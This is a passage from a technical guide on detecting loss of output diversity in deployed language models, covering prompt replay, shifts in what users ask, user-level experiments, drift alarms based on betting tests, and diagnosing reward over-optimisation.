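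As in a probe set, 16 responses per prefix is a reasonable default for measuring entropy, and two are enough for average pairwise distance. With 2,000 prefixes and two responses from each policy, a replay takes 8,000 generations. If the change in distance has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prefixes, the average change has a standard error of 0.15 / √2,000, or about 0.0034, so a fall in average distance from 0.18 to 0.17 would be about three standard errors.

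The accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts is not enough for measuring diversity. An error by a factor of 1.5 is tolerable for a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 responses, but in an effective number of output types it would be about 0.58 bits of entropy, which is more than many of the losses a team hopes to detect.

### Old responses inside the prefix

The first message of a conversation contains only the user's words. Prompts taken from later in the conversation also include responses from the model that originally served it, and any model that continues from there tends to produce similar responses.

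*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in conversations where one model wrote every response but the last and another wrote the last one. On a test in which users keep adding instructions, the switch changed the final model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with conversations in which it wrote every response. On questions about a text passage, switches between GPT-5 models had almost no effect. That may help explain why Williams and colleagues found small prefix errors, since all four of their deployments came from the GPT-5 series. A team that moves to another provider's model cannot assume its prefix errors will be as small.

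Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, observed the copying more directly in agents that work through a series of related tasks. On shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. When given the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that models tend to repeat refusals and flattery from earlier in a conversation but are much less likely to repeat factual errors.

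Replaying logged conversations to compare diversity probably makes the two models look more alike than they are, because a model tends to copy the style of the earlier replies. If the old model ended every answer with a bulleted summary, the new one may do so too when it continues the old model's conversations, although it would rarely do so in its own. In conversations logged after the launch, the old model copies the new one's style instead.

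Removing the assistant's earlier responses can itself change the results. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replayed recorded user messages with neutral text in place of those responses. Results changed even when the replacement text was as long as the original, and the direction varied by model and task. Choi and colleagues found that summarising a stronger model's history reduced copying but also cut a weaker model's average success from 28.6% to 14.7%. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that the effect can also depend on whose responses are removed. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS did better when their own earlier responses were removed, but worse when the originally logged responses were removed.

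The main result is cleanest when it comes from first messages alone, with later turns reported separately. For later turns, the team can replay one set of conversation prefixes from before the launch and one from after it. If the new model's replies are less varied than the old model's on both sets, the earlier replies contained in the prefixes are unlikely to explain the difference.

A replay also holds the user's side of the conversation constant, so it cannot show how people would have reacted to the new responses. Measuring that requires an experiment in which users can adapt. In preliminary work, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

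### Keeping the old model and protecting users

A company that runs its own models can preserve the old weights, but it also needs the old system prompt, sampling settings, router and serving software. The search index is harder to handle because an old index contains nothing about recent events, so the old model may give the same apology to every question about them. Running both models with the current index as well would show whether the difference in diversity comes from the models or from the documents they retrieve.

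When a provider retires a model, a company that rents it loses its baseline. Before then, the company can store many of the model's responses to a large sample of recent prompts. It can use these responses for later comparisons, but the prompts will age like those in any other probe set.

Replaying prompts can also help estimate the total change across several models. If model B is 0.2 bits less diverse than model A on one period's traffic, and model C is 0.3 bits less diverse than B on traffic from a year later, the total loss from A to C is about 0.5 bits. That sum is exact only if A and B would still have differed by 0.2 bits on the later prompts.

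Replay also means processing private conversations again. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and they automatically removed identifying details first. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Their rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. A replay study of diversity with similar exclusions would miss any narrowing confined to, say, summaries of uploaded documents.

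Removing personal details can also affect diversity. A request for a wedding speech gives a model less to work with once the names and anecdotes are gone. The comparison is still fair because both models receive the same edited text, but the measured diversity may differ from what users experience. Since a replay creates many new texts from each private conversation, a careful team would keep only the labels and distances and delete the responses.

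### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside auditors have no access to production logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could use WildChat instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final responses to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these responses differed from production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. When two models differed, the forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified the better one 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

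Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. WildChat rates correlated with production rates at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use as for the others. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% of the sample the user only said hello.

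Auditors usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding the reasoning raised the average error from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 on misbehaviour that graders normally use the reasoning to judge. This would matter less for diversity, which an auditor can measure from the responses alone.

An auditor could send WildChat prompts several times each to an old and a new version of a commercial model while the provider still offers both. Sheahan and Carroll used a similar method to compare misbehaviour across companies, running each of 10,000 prompts once through 15 models from four developers. However, WildChat prompts do not reflect what users currently ask, so this kind of audit amounts to running a very large probe set.

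## When the model changes what users ask

Reweighting, probe sets and replay all remove changes in demand from the comparison. That makes sense when the changes come from school holidays or a tax deadline, but the model can also change demand. If an assistant starts to write nearly the same story for everyone, some people will stop asking for stories. A team that removes this change from its figures leaves out part of the harm the narrower model has done.

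### How a policy shapes its own inputs

Users learn from experience what an assistant does well. Someone who gets two dull poems may then use the assistant only for emails, or start writing longer instructions. Other users leave, and the kinds of requests they made become less common.

The product can steer what users ask by suggesting prompts. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) notes that various commercial chatbots already offer a few prompts to try. If many users click the same one, the mix of requests narrows. Users' later messages in a conversation are also partly reactions to the model's earlier answers.

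A policy therefore affects the outputs along two paths:

policy → outputs

policy → earlier outputs → later requests → outputs

The direct effect of a new policy runs along the first path only, with requests held as they would have been under the old policy. The total effect includes both paths. Write V(policy, mix) for output diversity, m_old for the mix of requests that arises under the old policy, and m_new for the mix that the same people would send in the same weeks under the new one. Then

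direct effect = V(new, m_old) − V(old, m_old)

indirect effect = V(new, m_new) − V(new, m_old)

total effect = V(new, m_new) − V(old, m_old),

and the first two add up to the third.

When half of the requests to the three-context assistant are creative, cutting the creative outputs from 32 types to 8 lowers pooled entropy from 4.75 to 3.75 bits, a direct effect of −1 bit. If disappointed users then switch half of their creative requests to code, entropy falls further to 3.25 bits, for a total effect of −1.5 bits.

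The decomposition that averages over both mixes would assign −0.75 bits to the policy and −0.75 bits to the mix. The arithmetic is correct, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that users caused half of the fall, since the requests changed only because the policy did. A "mix effect" measures how much of a change came through the requests, but doesn't explain why the requests changed.

The indirect effect can also be positive. If users notice that the stories have become alike and start asking for "five completely different ideas", outputs become more varied again. The total effect is then smaller than the direct one, because users are requesting variety that the model used to produce without being asked.

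*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that change the data they are later applied to. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Their "decoupled" risk measures one model's prediction error on the distribution that results from deploying another. Replaying prompts from the old model's time through the new model is the same kind of calculation, except that it measures diversity instead of prediction error.

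Their theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Live chat traffic violates this assumption because demand also changes with the seasons and the news. Comparing the months before and after a launch therefore does not measure the total effect, even though both paths contribute to the difference.

The theory also says that when a developer keeps retraining on recent traffic, the process settles, under certain conditions, on the best model for the data its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable and show that it need not be the best model overall, because a different one might have produced different data and done better on it. Similarly, a diversity chart could stay flat for a year because users have stopped asking for the things the model does in only one way.

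### Measuring both effects in one experiment

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how a model upgrade affected image quality, both directly and indirectly. They gave 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. They randomly assigned each participant to DALL·E 2, the newer DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with a language model that rewrote the prompts. Participants did not know which one they had. The researchers then ran the prompts from the first two groups through both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

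The table shows average similarity to the target, relative to DALL·E 2 users' prompts on DALL·E 2.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL·E 2 | Run on DALL·E 3 | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 | +0.0084 |
| DALL·E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 | +0.0144 |

The upgrade's total effect was 0.0164. The better model accounted for 0.0084 of that, or 51%, when given the old prompts. The rest came from people writing different prompts for the better model. Their prompts were 24% longer on average, and they were more likely to refine their previous attempt than to start over.

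On DALL·E 3 users' prompts, however, the difference between the models was 0.0144, or 88% of the total. The longer prompts barely helped DALL·E 2 (the gain of 0.0020 could be due to chance). A team that replays prompts from after a launch is making the comparison in the second row of the table, because its users have already adapted to the new model. To estimate the direct effect as defined here, it needs prompts from before the launch or from people still using the old model.

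The group whose prompts a language model rewrote lost 58% of the benefit of DALL·E 3. Users did not see the rewriting, so it counts as part of the policy, and a replay has to start from the words the user typed.

The experiment measured how close images came to a target, not how varied they were. Each person took part in a single session of up to 25 minutes. The best fifth of participants earned an $8 bonus, so all participants had a reason to adapt that someone drafting an email does not have.

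### Do ordinary users adapt?

Over months of normal use, people seem to change much less. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Across all traffic, simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users' habits barely changed. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, about a third of the increase across all users. Most of the overall shift came from new users, who arrived with different habits.

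Zhu and colleagues found something similar in the phrasing of requests. They studied the opening messages of 139,535 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users and separated the task from the words around it, such as "please" or "can you help me". Users kept bringing new tasks at a steady rate but settled on two to four ways of asking within about five conversations.

A change of model may loosen these habits. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing differed more between their last GPT-3.5 requests and their first GPT-4 requests than it did among those last GPT-3.5 requests. This is weak evidence that the new model caused the change, because the users chose when to switch. The requests compared across the switch were also further apart in sequence than those compared within GPT-3.5, so they would probably have differed somewhat more even without a new model.

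These findings suggest that a new model changes what users ask more by affecting who arrives and who leaves than by changing established users' habits. But Hicke and Tomlinson averaged over many users, which would hide changes in opposite directions, and they did not test what happened when Microsoft changed the model.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis study

The most direct attempt to link changes in demand to model updates is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. It proposes that models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn them again from new data, until alternative views fade. In the paper's mathematical model, users mistake the assistant's view for independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier views. With N − 1 users, the group becomes confident in a false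 belief if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the weight that the assistant gives to each user's view and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the assistant's. For 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, most of which came from software using the site as a free service. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, and the main analysis used the concepts in users' messages that related to morality, politics or religion. The study therefore measures the variety of what people write to the model. A fall in that variety would be a change in the input mix, which could make the outputs less varied.

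Their main measure, lineage diversity, uses a tree that groups about 5.4 million concepts into small clusters, and those into larger ones. For two concepts drawn at random, u and v, it finds the smallest cluster that contains both. With |T| for the size of the whole tree and |T_uv| for the size of that cluster, the score is

1 − log(average of |T| / |T_uv|) / log |T|.

The score is 1 if all pairs are unrelated and 0 if all concepts are the same. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if each pair's smallest shared cluster had 1,000 members.

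Because the formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, even a little repetition lowers the score sharply. If one concept made up 10% of all mentions and all other pairs were unrelated, only 1% of pairs would be identical, but the score would drop to about 0.33. A few automated accounts that escaped the filter could therefore change the results considerably.

Over the year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. However, the GPT-3.5-turbo trend was downward when the analysis covered all concepts, and also when it used an alternative measure of value-laden ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that users could choose between the two models, so either trend may partly reflect people moving certain topics from one model to the other.

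They then tested whether the trend in diversity changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which involves fitting one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, then checking whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. The idea is that most other influences, such as the growing popularity of chatbots, change gradually and would not cause an abrupt change in slope on that day.

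On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. The evidence was strongest for the first update of GPT-3.5-turbo, where the downturn was significant on all six measures. For the second update, it was significant on only two, and one measure, topic entropy, rose slightly (p = 0.06).

### How far the causal reading holds

Qiu and colleagues call these results "early-stage evidence" and say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. A kink in a time series can have causes other than the new version. News of a release may attract different users in the same week, and a smoothly curving trend can look like a sharp bend if the fitted curves have the wrong shape. A useful check is to repeat the test on many dates without a switch and count how often it finds a kink.

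To account for changes in who used the site, the researchers also ran a regression on the most active 1% of users, comparing each person's messages after fewer version switches with their messages after more. It controlled for date, language and the person's share of GPT-3.5 use, among other things. Diversity was lower after more switches on all six measures, but the difference was significant on only two, and the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07). All six measures describe the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

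The evidence is therefore weaker when the analysis holds the users constant. This would happen if new users caused much of the change, as they did on Bing Copilot. However, a smaller sample also makes significant results less likely, and the main regression covered only 181 users.

WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which people in the same office or university may share. When Hicke and Tomlinson prepared a later, larger edition of the data, they discarded 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses that looked shared or unusually busy. Some of the "most active users" in the Lock-in study may have been groups of people or scripts.

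The concepts came from whole conversations, not just opening messages. If a new version raised the same few arguments with everyone, users would mention those arguments in their replies, and their messages would become less diverse even if nobody had changed their views or their reasons for using the assistant.

The study gives a monitoring team a reason to compare the date of any change in what users ask with the dates of its own updates before treating the change as outside its control. It does not establish that a loop between models and people is narrowing opinion.

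### Assigning users to policies for weeks

A developer can measure the total effect by randomly assigning users to the old or the new policy and keeping them there for several weeks. Both groups experience the same holidays and news, so a lasting difference in outputs that is larger than chance would explain comes from the policy, including its effect on what users ask. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run such experiments. They add that outsiders could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's responses.

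The team has to assign each user, rather than each conversation, to one policy. Otherwise users would meet both policies, and habits formed with one would carry over to the other. Habits can also spread across an app. Holtz and colleagues found that personal recommendations on Spotify affected what people played from parts of the app outside the experiment.

The team can estimate the direct effect from the same experiment. People write their first message after the assignment before seeing any response from the new policy, so the two groups' first messages differ only by chance, provided that the product does not announce the new model. A difference in the variety of the responses to those messages is a direct effect. If the gap widens or shrinks over the following weeks, that suggests users are adapting. The team can replay both groups' later prompts through both policies to fill in all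 four cells of a table like the one for DALL·E.

When people leave during the experiment, their group's pooled outputs reflect the departures because those people stop contributing, but an average over individual users leaves them out because diversity can't be measured for someone with no conversations. The team should report how many people in each group are still active, and compare the mix of requests sent before the experiment by those who left and those who stayed.

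Such experiments need many users. If each user has ten conversations, correlated as in the earlier bootstrap example, the team needs about 8,200 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the creative share from 25% to 24%. Companies with large products mostly release new models gradually anyway. If users get the new model in random order, the team only has to keep the last group on the old model a few weeks longer.

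How long the test should run depends on how often people use the product. If users need about five conversations to settle into a way of asking, someone who visits once a week needs more than a month. Established users may also keep habits from the old model, so their results could understate the eventual change. New users form their habits with whichever policy they get, so the team should analyse them separately.

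Even a long experiment misses effects that reach both groups. Users share prompts with friends, and people who still have the old model also read articles about the new one. If the company trains its next model on conversations from both groups, the effect of that training will not appear as a difference between the groups.

### Cheaper checks in existing logs

A team can narrow down the source of a demand shift without an experiment. The simplest check is to compare first messages with later ones. If the mix of first messages is stable but follow-up messages have become more alike, the model's responses are probably shaping the rest of the conversation. The model can also influence first messages, because people remember earlier conversations and may have clicked on a suggested prompt. A new account's first message is the closest thing in the logs to demand that the model has not influenced,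 and it helps to record whether the user typed it or clicked it.

Comparing new users with established ones shows whether a shift came from new arrivals. Hicke and Tomlinson took people who used Bing Copilot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they first appeared. They left out anyone who had been active in the previous three months, so that the rest were probably new. They found that people who joined later already matched the trends in the whole population. But new users may have come because of the new model. If an update adds image tools and attracts designers, the resulting change in what users ask is part of the update's total effect, even though no existing user has changed.

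The third check follows a fixed cohort, such as everyone who was active in the month before a launch. Suppose the cohort consists of 50 writers, who make 80% creative requests, and 50 office workers, who make 20%, all equally active. Half of their combined requests are creative. If 25 writers leave after the launch, the creative share falls to 40%, even though the remaining users make the same kinds of requests as before. A team that studied only the remaining users would find no adaptation and might conclude that the model had no effect. The check therefore compares the rate at which writers leave before and after the launch.

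A cohort's requests may also narrow under an unchanged model. Over their time on Bing Copilot, users came to pursue roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of purpose and topic, as they moved from trying things out to repeating what they liked. Those who remain in an old cohort will also tend to be the ones who varied their phrasing from the start. Among Zhu and colleagues' users, an increase of 0.01 in the average distance between the phrasings of someone's first few requests was associated with about 5% to 6% longer use of the service. The fairest comparison is with an earlier cohort after the same length of use. If people who joined in January had narrowed their requests by 15% after 20 days of use, and those who joined just before a new model launched in June had narrowed theirs by 30% at the same point, the new model might explain the extra 15 points.

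## Deciding whether the policy has narrowed

A team that stratifies, reweights, probes and replays its traffic gets several diversity figures for the same week that do not always agree. After an alert, it makes sense to start with the easiest checks, those of the logs and the classifier, because a fault in either would make the rest of the work pointless.

### An order of work after an alert

1. Check the logging and the configuration. Compare the number of logged conversations with an independent count, such as billing records. Confirm that the classifier, the length limit and the rule for duplicates are the same as before. List every recent change to the weights, system prompt, temperature, router and search index.
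2. Compare each context's share of traffic with its share in the reference period, including the "unassigned" context.
3. Compare diversity within each context, using equal sample sizes.
4. Compute diversity at the reference mix, both as the average of the context entropies and as the entropy of the pooled outputs.
5. Run the probe set through the same route as users' requests.
6. Replay recent prompts through the old and new policies if the results so far conflict.

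The first four steps need only existing logs, while the last two need new responses.

A new system prompt in the week of the alert is an obvious possible cause, but other things may have changed at the same time. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompts, the model, retrieval, tools, user feedback and the rules on refusals as places where drift can occur. Step 3 matters even if the overall figure looks normal, because in Kaplan's tests the effects of harmful training were so concentrated in particular kinds of question that a single overall score would not have shown them.

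The table shows the pattern each cause produces in its simplest form. "Stored responses" are a fixed set of old responses that the team rescores with its current classifier.

| Cause | Live marginal | Traffic shares | Reference-mix average | Reference-mix marginal | Probes (per prompt) | Stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand shift alone | Rises or falls | Change | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |
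| Narrowing alone | Falls | Steady | Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| Narrowing masked by broader demand | Steady or rises | Change | Falls | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| Cross-context convergence | Falls | Steady | Steady | Falls | Steady | Steady |
| Measurement fault: changed output classifier | Rises or falls | Steady | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Change |
| Measurement fault: missing logs | Rises or falls | Seem to change | Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady |

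Missing logs produce the same pattern as a demand shift. If a software error drops every Hindi conversation from the logs, the Hindi share falls as if those users had left. Only the independent count in step 1 reveals the difference. Masked narrowing never sets off an alert on the live marginal, so the team also needs alerts on the reference-mix figures and the probes.

### Detecting a changed classifier

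Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tests the idea of stored responses on a related problem. Many companies use a language model as a judge to score their product's responses, and a falling score could mean a worse product or a stricter judge. Li set aside 200 responses with human ratings and had the current judge rescore one of them for every five new responses. Changes in the product cannot affect the old responses, so a shift in their scores points to a change in the judge.

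In the hardest test, Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered its scores and made the product look worse. In half of the runs, the product actually got worse too. If the product alarm came first, the system waited for up to 300 more responses in case the judge alarm followed. It correctly reported a changed judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in all 120 on summaries. It did not assess whether the product had also declined, because scores from a changed judge can't establish that.

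The method failed when Li used only 50 old responses and scored one for every 20 new ones. When the judge's scores were artificially lowered, the system wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product alarm went off long before the judge alarm. A diversity team that works in weekly batches can avoid this problem by scoring its whole stored set before it reads the new figures. The team doesn't need human ratings to detect a change, since the ratings are constant and cancel when it compares old and new scores. Human ratings would help it decide which version of the classifier is better.

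### A case in which the measurements disagree

Suppose the live marginal has fallen by 0.6 bits since last quarter. Reweighting the pooled outputs to last quarter's mix reduces the fall to 0.1 bits (95% interval for the change: −0.3 to +0.1). On the probe set, which measures the variety of responses to each prompt, the fall is 0.4 bits (−0.5 to −0.3). The stored responses score the same as before.

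Comparing the live marginal with the reweighted figure suggests that a demand shift caused about 0.5 bits of the fall. The interval for the reweighted figure includes both zero change and a fall of 0.3 bits, so the policy may still have narrowed.

The probe result and the reweighted result differ by 0.3 bits. If their errors are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about 0.08 to 0.52 bits, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At least four others are plausible:

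| Explanation | Next measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe set overrepresents a context that has narrowed | Average the existing probe results with the reference weights | The fall shrinks to about 0.1 bits |
| Responses to one prompt have become more alike, but responses to different prompts have become less alike | Pool the existing probe responses at the reference weights | The entropy of the pool falls by only about 0.1 bits |
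| Live prompts within contexts have become more varied and offset the narrowing | Replay both quarters' prompts through the old policy | At the same mix of contexts, its pooled outputs are about 0.3 bits more varied on the new prompts |
| The fall is peculiar to the probes, for example because they leaked into training | Run fresh prompts from last quarter's traffic through both policies | The fresh prompts show a much smaller fall per prompt |

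The team should begin with the first two measurements because they need no new responses. Suppose only creative writing has narrowed, by 1 bit, and it makes up 40% of the probes but 10% of the reference mix. The probe average then falls by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. The reweighted figure falls by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits if the contexts share no output types. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because they give creative writing different weights.

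In that case, the team can conclude that the policy has narrowed in creative writing, but that most of the fall in live diversity came from a change in what users asked for. The small overall figure should not reassure the team too much, because a loss of 1 bit means that people who ask for stories now get half the effective number of types.

If the first two measurements don't explain the gap, the replay is the better next step. Running the new quarter's prompts through both policies shows how much the policy has narrowed on current requests, and adding the old quarter's prompts shows whether requests have become more varied. More than one explanation may be true, so the team should check that the effects it finds add up to roughly 0.3 bits.

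### Setting the alarm

With enough data, even a trivial fall in diversity will be statistically significant. Before seeing the results, a team therefore needs to choose the smallest fall worth acting on. Converting bits to an effective number of output types makes this choice easier to discuss. A fall of 0.1 bits reduces that number by about 7%, 0.2 bits by 13%, and 0.5 bits by 29%.

Before setting such a limit in their test, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with seven variants to see what distances are typical. One variant differed only in its sampling settings, and another had no safety training. A diversity team can do the same with changes it considers harmless, such as a slight cut in temperature, and set its limit above the distances those changes produce.

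Suppose the limit is a fall of 0.2 bits. If the whole interval is below −0.2, as with the probe result of −0.5 to −0.3, the team acts. If the whole interval is above −0.2, the team can leave the model alone. The reweighted result of −0.3 to +0.1 includes the limit, so the team needs more data. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many conversations.

Testing many contexts requires a stricter threshold in each one. Richter and colleagues' betting test signals a change when its running total reaches 20, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%. With ten contexts, the threshold for each has to be 10 / 0.05 = 200 to keep the combined risk at 5%. If the evidence grows at a steady rate, reaching 200 takes about 77% longer than reaching 20.

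That delay is usually worth accepting. Li monitored five quality ratings on six topics and allowed a 10% risk overall, so each of the 30 totals had to reach 300. The separate monitors could detect a mild decline on one topic, but a monitor that pooled the topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates.

Testing the data repeatedly also causes false alarms. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise an alarm even if the model is stable. A team that runs a 5% test every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the weeks are independent. Li repeated a 5% test after every new observation, which the paper describes as standard industry practice, and got false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67% on the other.

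Betting tests avoid this problem because their limit on false alarms applies to all checks of the data combined. In Li's comparison, a betting test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. When Li switched to a newer, slightly more lenient judge, the test detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. An older method with a carefully calibrated threshold had similarly few false alarms but detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs.

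Any method that calibrates its threshold on past data needs a period in which nothing was changing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) had no such period, because performance declined from the first turn in the conversations meant to serve as a stable baseline. As a result, no threshold for one of the metrics met the 5% target for false alarms in most configurations. A diversity team should check its reference period for a trend and compare first messages with other first messages.

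### WATCH and its adaptation to model outputs

WATCH, the monitoring system by Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild input shifts, uses a betting test to decide when to raise an alarm. For each new case, its main monitor calculates how unusual the case is, typically from the gap between the true outcome and the model's prediction. It then finds p, roughly the share of past cases that were at least as unusual. If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The system multiplies its running total by

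1 + b(p − 0.5),

where b is −1, 0 or 1, and it spreads its stake over the three values. With b at −1, a case more unusual than 95% of past ones multiplies the total by 1.45, and 13 such cases in a row take it from 1 past 100. An alarm at 100 limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

Reweighting starts only when the second monitor, which tracks only the inputs, detects a shift. In a test on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 cases, in a way that did not make the model's predictions less reliable. A version without reweighting raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. When the relation between people's characteristics and their spending changed instead, WATCH detected it after about 116 cases on average, compared with about 537 for an earlier method that tracks prediction errors directly.

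The limit on false alarms depends on accurate weights and a large enough set of past cases. Prinster and colleagues also corrected the general form of their theory by adding a condition that earlier versions of the paper omitted. A new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Independent cases meet this condition, but conversations by one user are not independent, so a team would do better to sample one conversation per user.

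Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular and image data with known true outcomes, and suggest language models and agents as future work. In their setting, the model is fixed and Y comes from the world. For example, a new microbe that makes sepsis more severe in children changes Y given X. In diversity monitoring, Y is the model's own response, so a change in Y given X means that the policy has changed. The monitoring team also gets Y immediately, whereas a hospital has to wait to learn who became ill.

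An open-ended request has no true response to compare with a prediction, so the test needs a different measure of unusualness. The similarity between two responses to the same prompt is a better score than the surprise of each output type under the old policy, which can miss narrowing completely. Suppose the team sorts responses into types, and the policy goes from 32 equally common types to 16 of them, still equally common. Every response still has a surprise of 5 bits under the old policy, but two responses now match once in 16 pairs instead of once in 32. If the test bets only on unusually similar pairs, an alarm indicates less variety and not just different responses.

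If the model itself changes what users ask, WATCH's result leaves that change out, as any reweighted figure does. Someone should therefore check whether the input monitor's alarms coincide with the team's model updates.

### From narrowing to over-optimisation

Confirmed narrowing does not prove over-optimisation. A policy can also narrow because it makes fewer mistakes, follows a format rule the developer chose, or runs at a lower temperature.

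A change in settings is the easiest explanation to test. The team can do a probe run with the new weights and the old temperature and system prompt. Restoring the old prompt will not remove a format rule learned in training, but the team can check whether the responses vary less in their ideas or only in their layout. A rule requiring bullet points should make outlines more alike without reducing the number of different arguments.

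Karouzos and colleagues ran a similar check on the Olmo 3 models that reason step by step. They suspected that the reasoning format might be making the final answers uniform, so they suppressed the reasoning. Variety rose slightly for stories, but the answers otherwise stayed about as uniform as before. Accuracy on school maths fell by 18%. They concluded that the narrowing was in the weights.

Next, the team checks whether the lost outputs were mistakes by measuring diversity among correct responses alone. It can also compare single-attempt accuracy with the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts. On the same maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the finished reasoning model 93%, yet all the models solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training had therefore made the model more reliable without noticeably reducing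 the range of problems it could solve. A fall in the 16-attempt figure would be more worrying, because it would mean the model had lost useful approaches.

Stable accuracy does not rule out a serious loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study of AI agents by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. High diversity does not prove quality either. The Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's variety in story-writing, but a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

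To tell whether the model is over-optimised, the team needs the reward scores and a measure of quality that was not used in training. For open-ended work, the best measure is blind comparison by people, since a language model judge may share the reward's biases. If the company has saved versions of the model from different stages of training, the team can plot reward, human preference and diversity for each. Over-optimisation begins where the reward keeps rising but human preference levels off or falls. Bajaj summarises earlier experiments in which this pattern appeared once training had moved a model beyond a certain distance from its starting point. Bajaj also notes that developers do not usually run human evaluations alongside training, so the problem can remain hidden until after release.

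A replay can link the reward to the particular outputs that disappeared. The team takes old responses of types that the new policy no longer gives, pairs them with new responses to the same prompts, and has both people and the reward score them:

- If people and the reward both prefer the new responses, training has probably removed worse ones.
- If the reward prefers the new responses but people like both equally or prefer the old ones, the reward has probably removed variety without a benefit to users. This is strong evidence of over-optimisation.
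- If the reward has no preference, the narrowing probably came from somewhere else, such as the example answers in supervised fine-tuning.

Comparing single responses misses some of the harm, because a person who reads one story doesn't notice that everyone else got much the same one. The team should also show people several responses from each policy to the same prompt and ask which set they prefer. If they prefer the new policy's single responses but the old policy's sets, the new policy is better for someone who asks once and worse for someone who wants alternatives. The company then has to decide how much quality in a single response it would give up for more variety.
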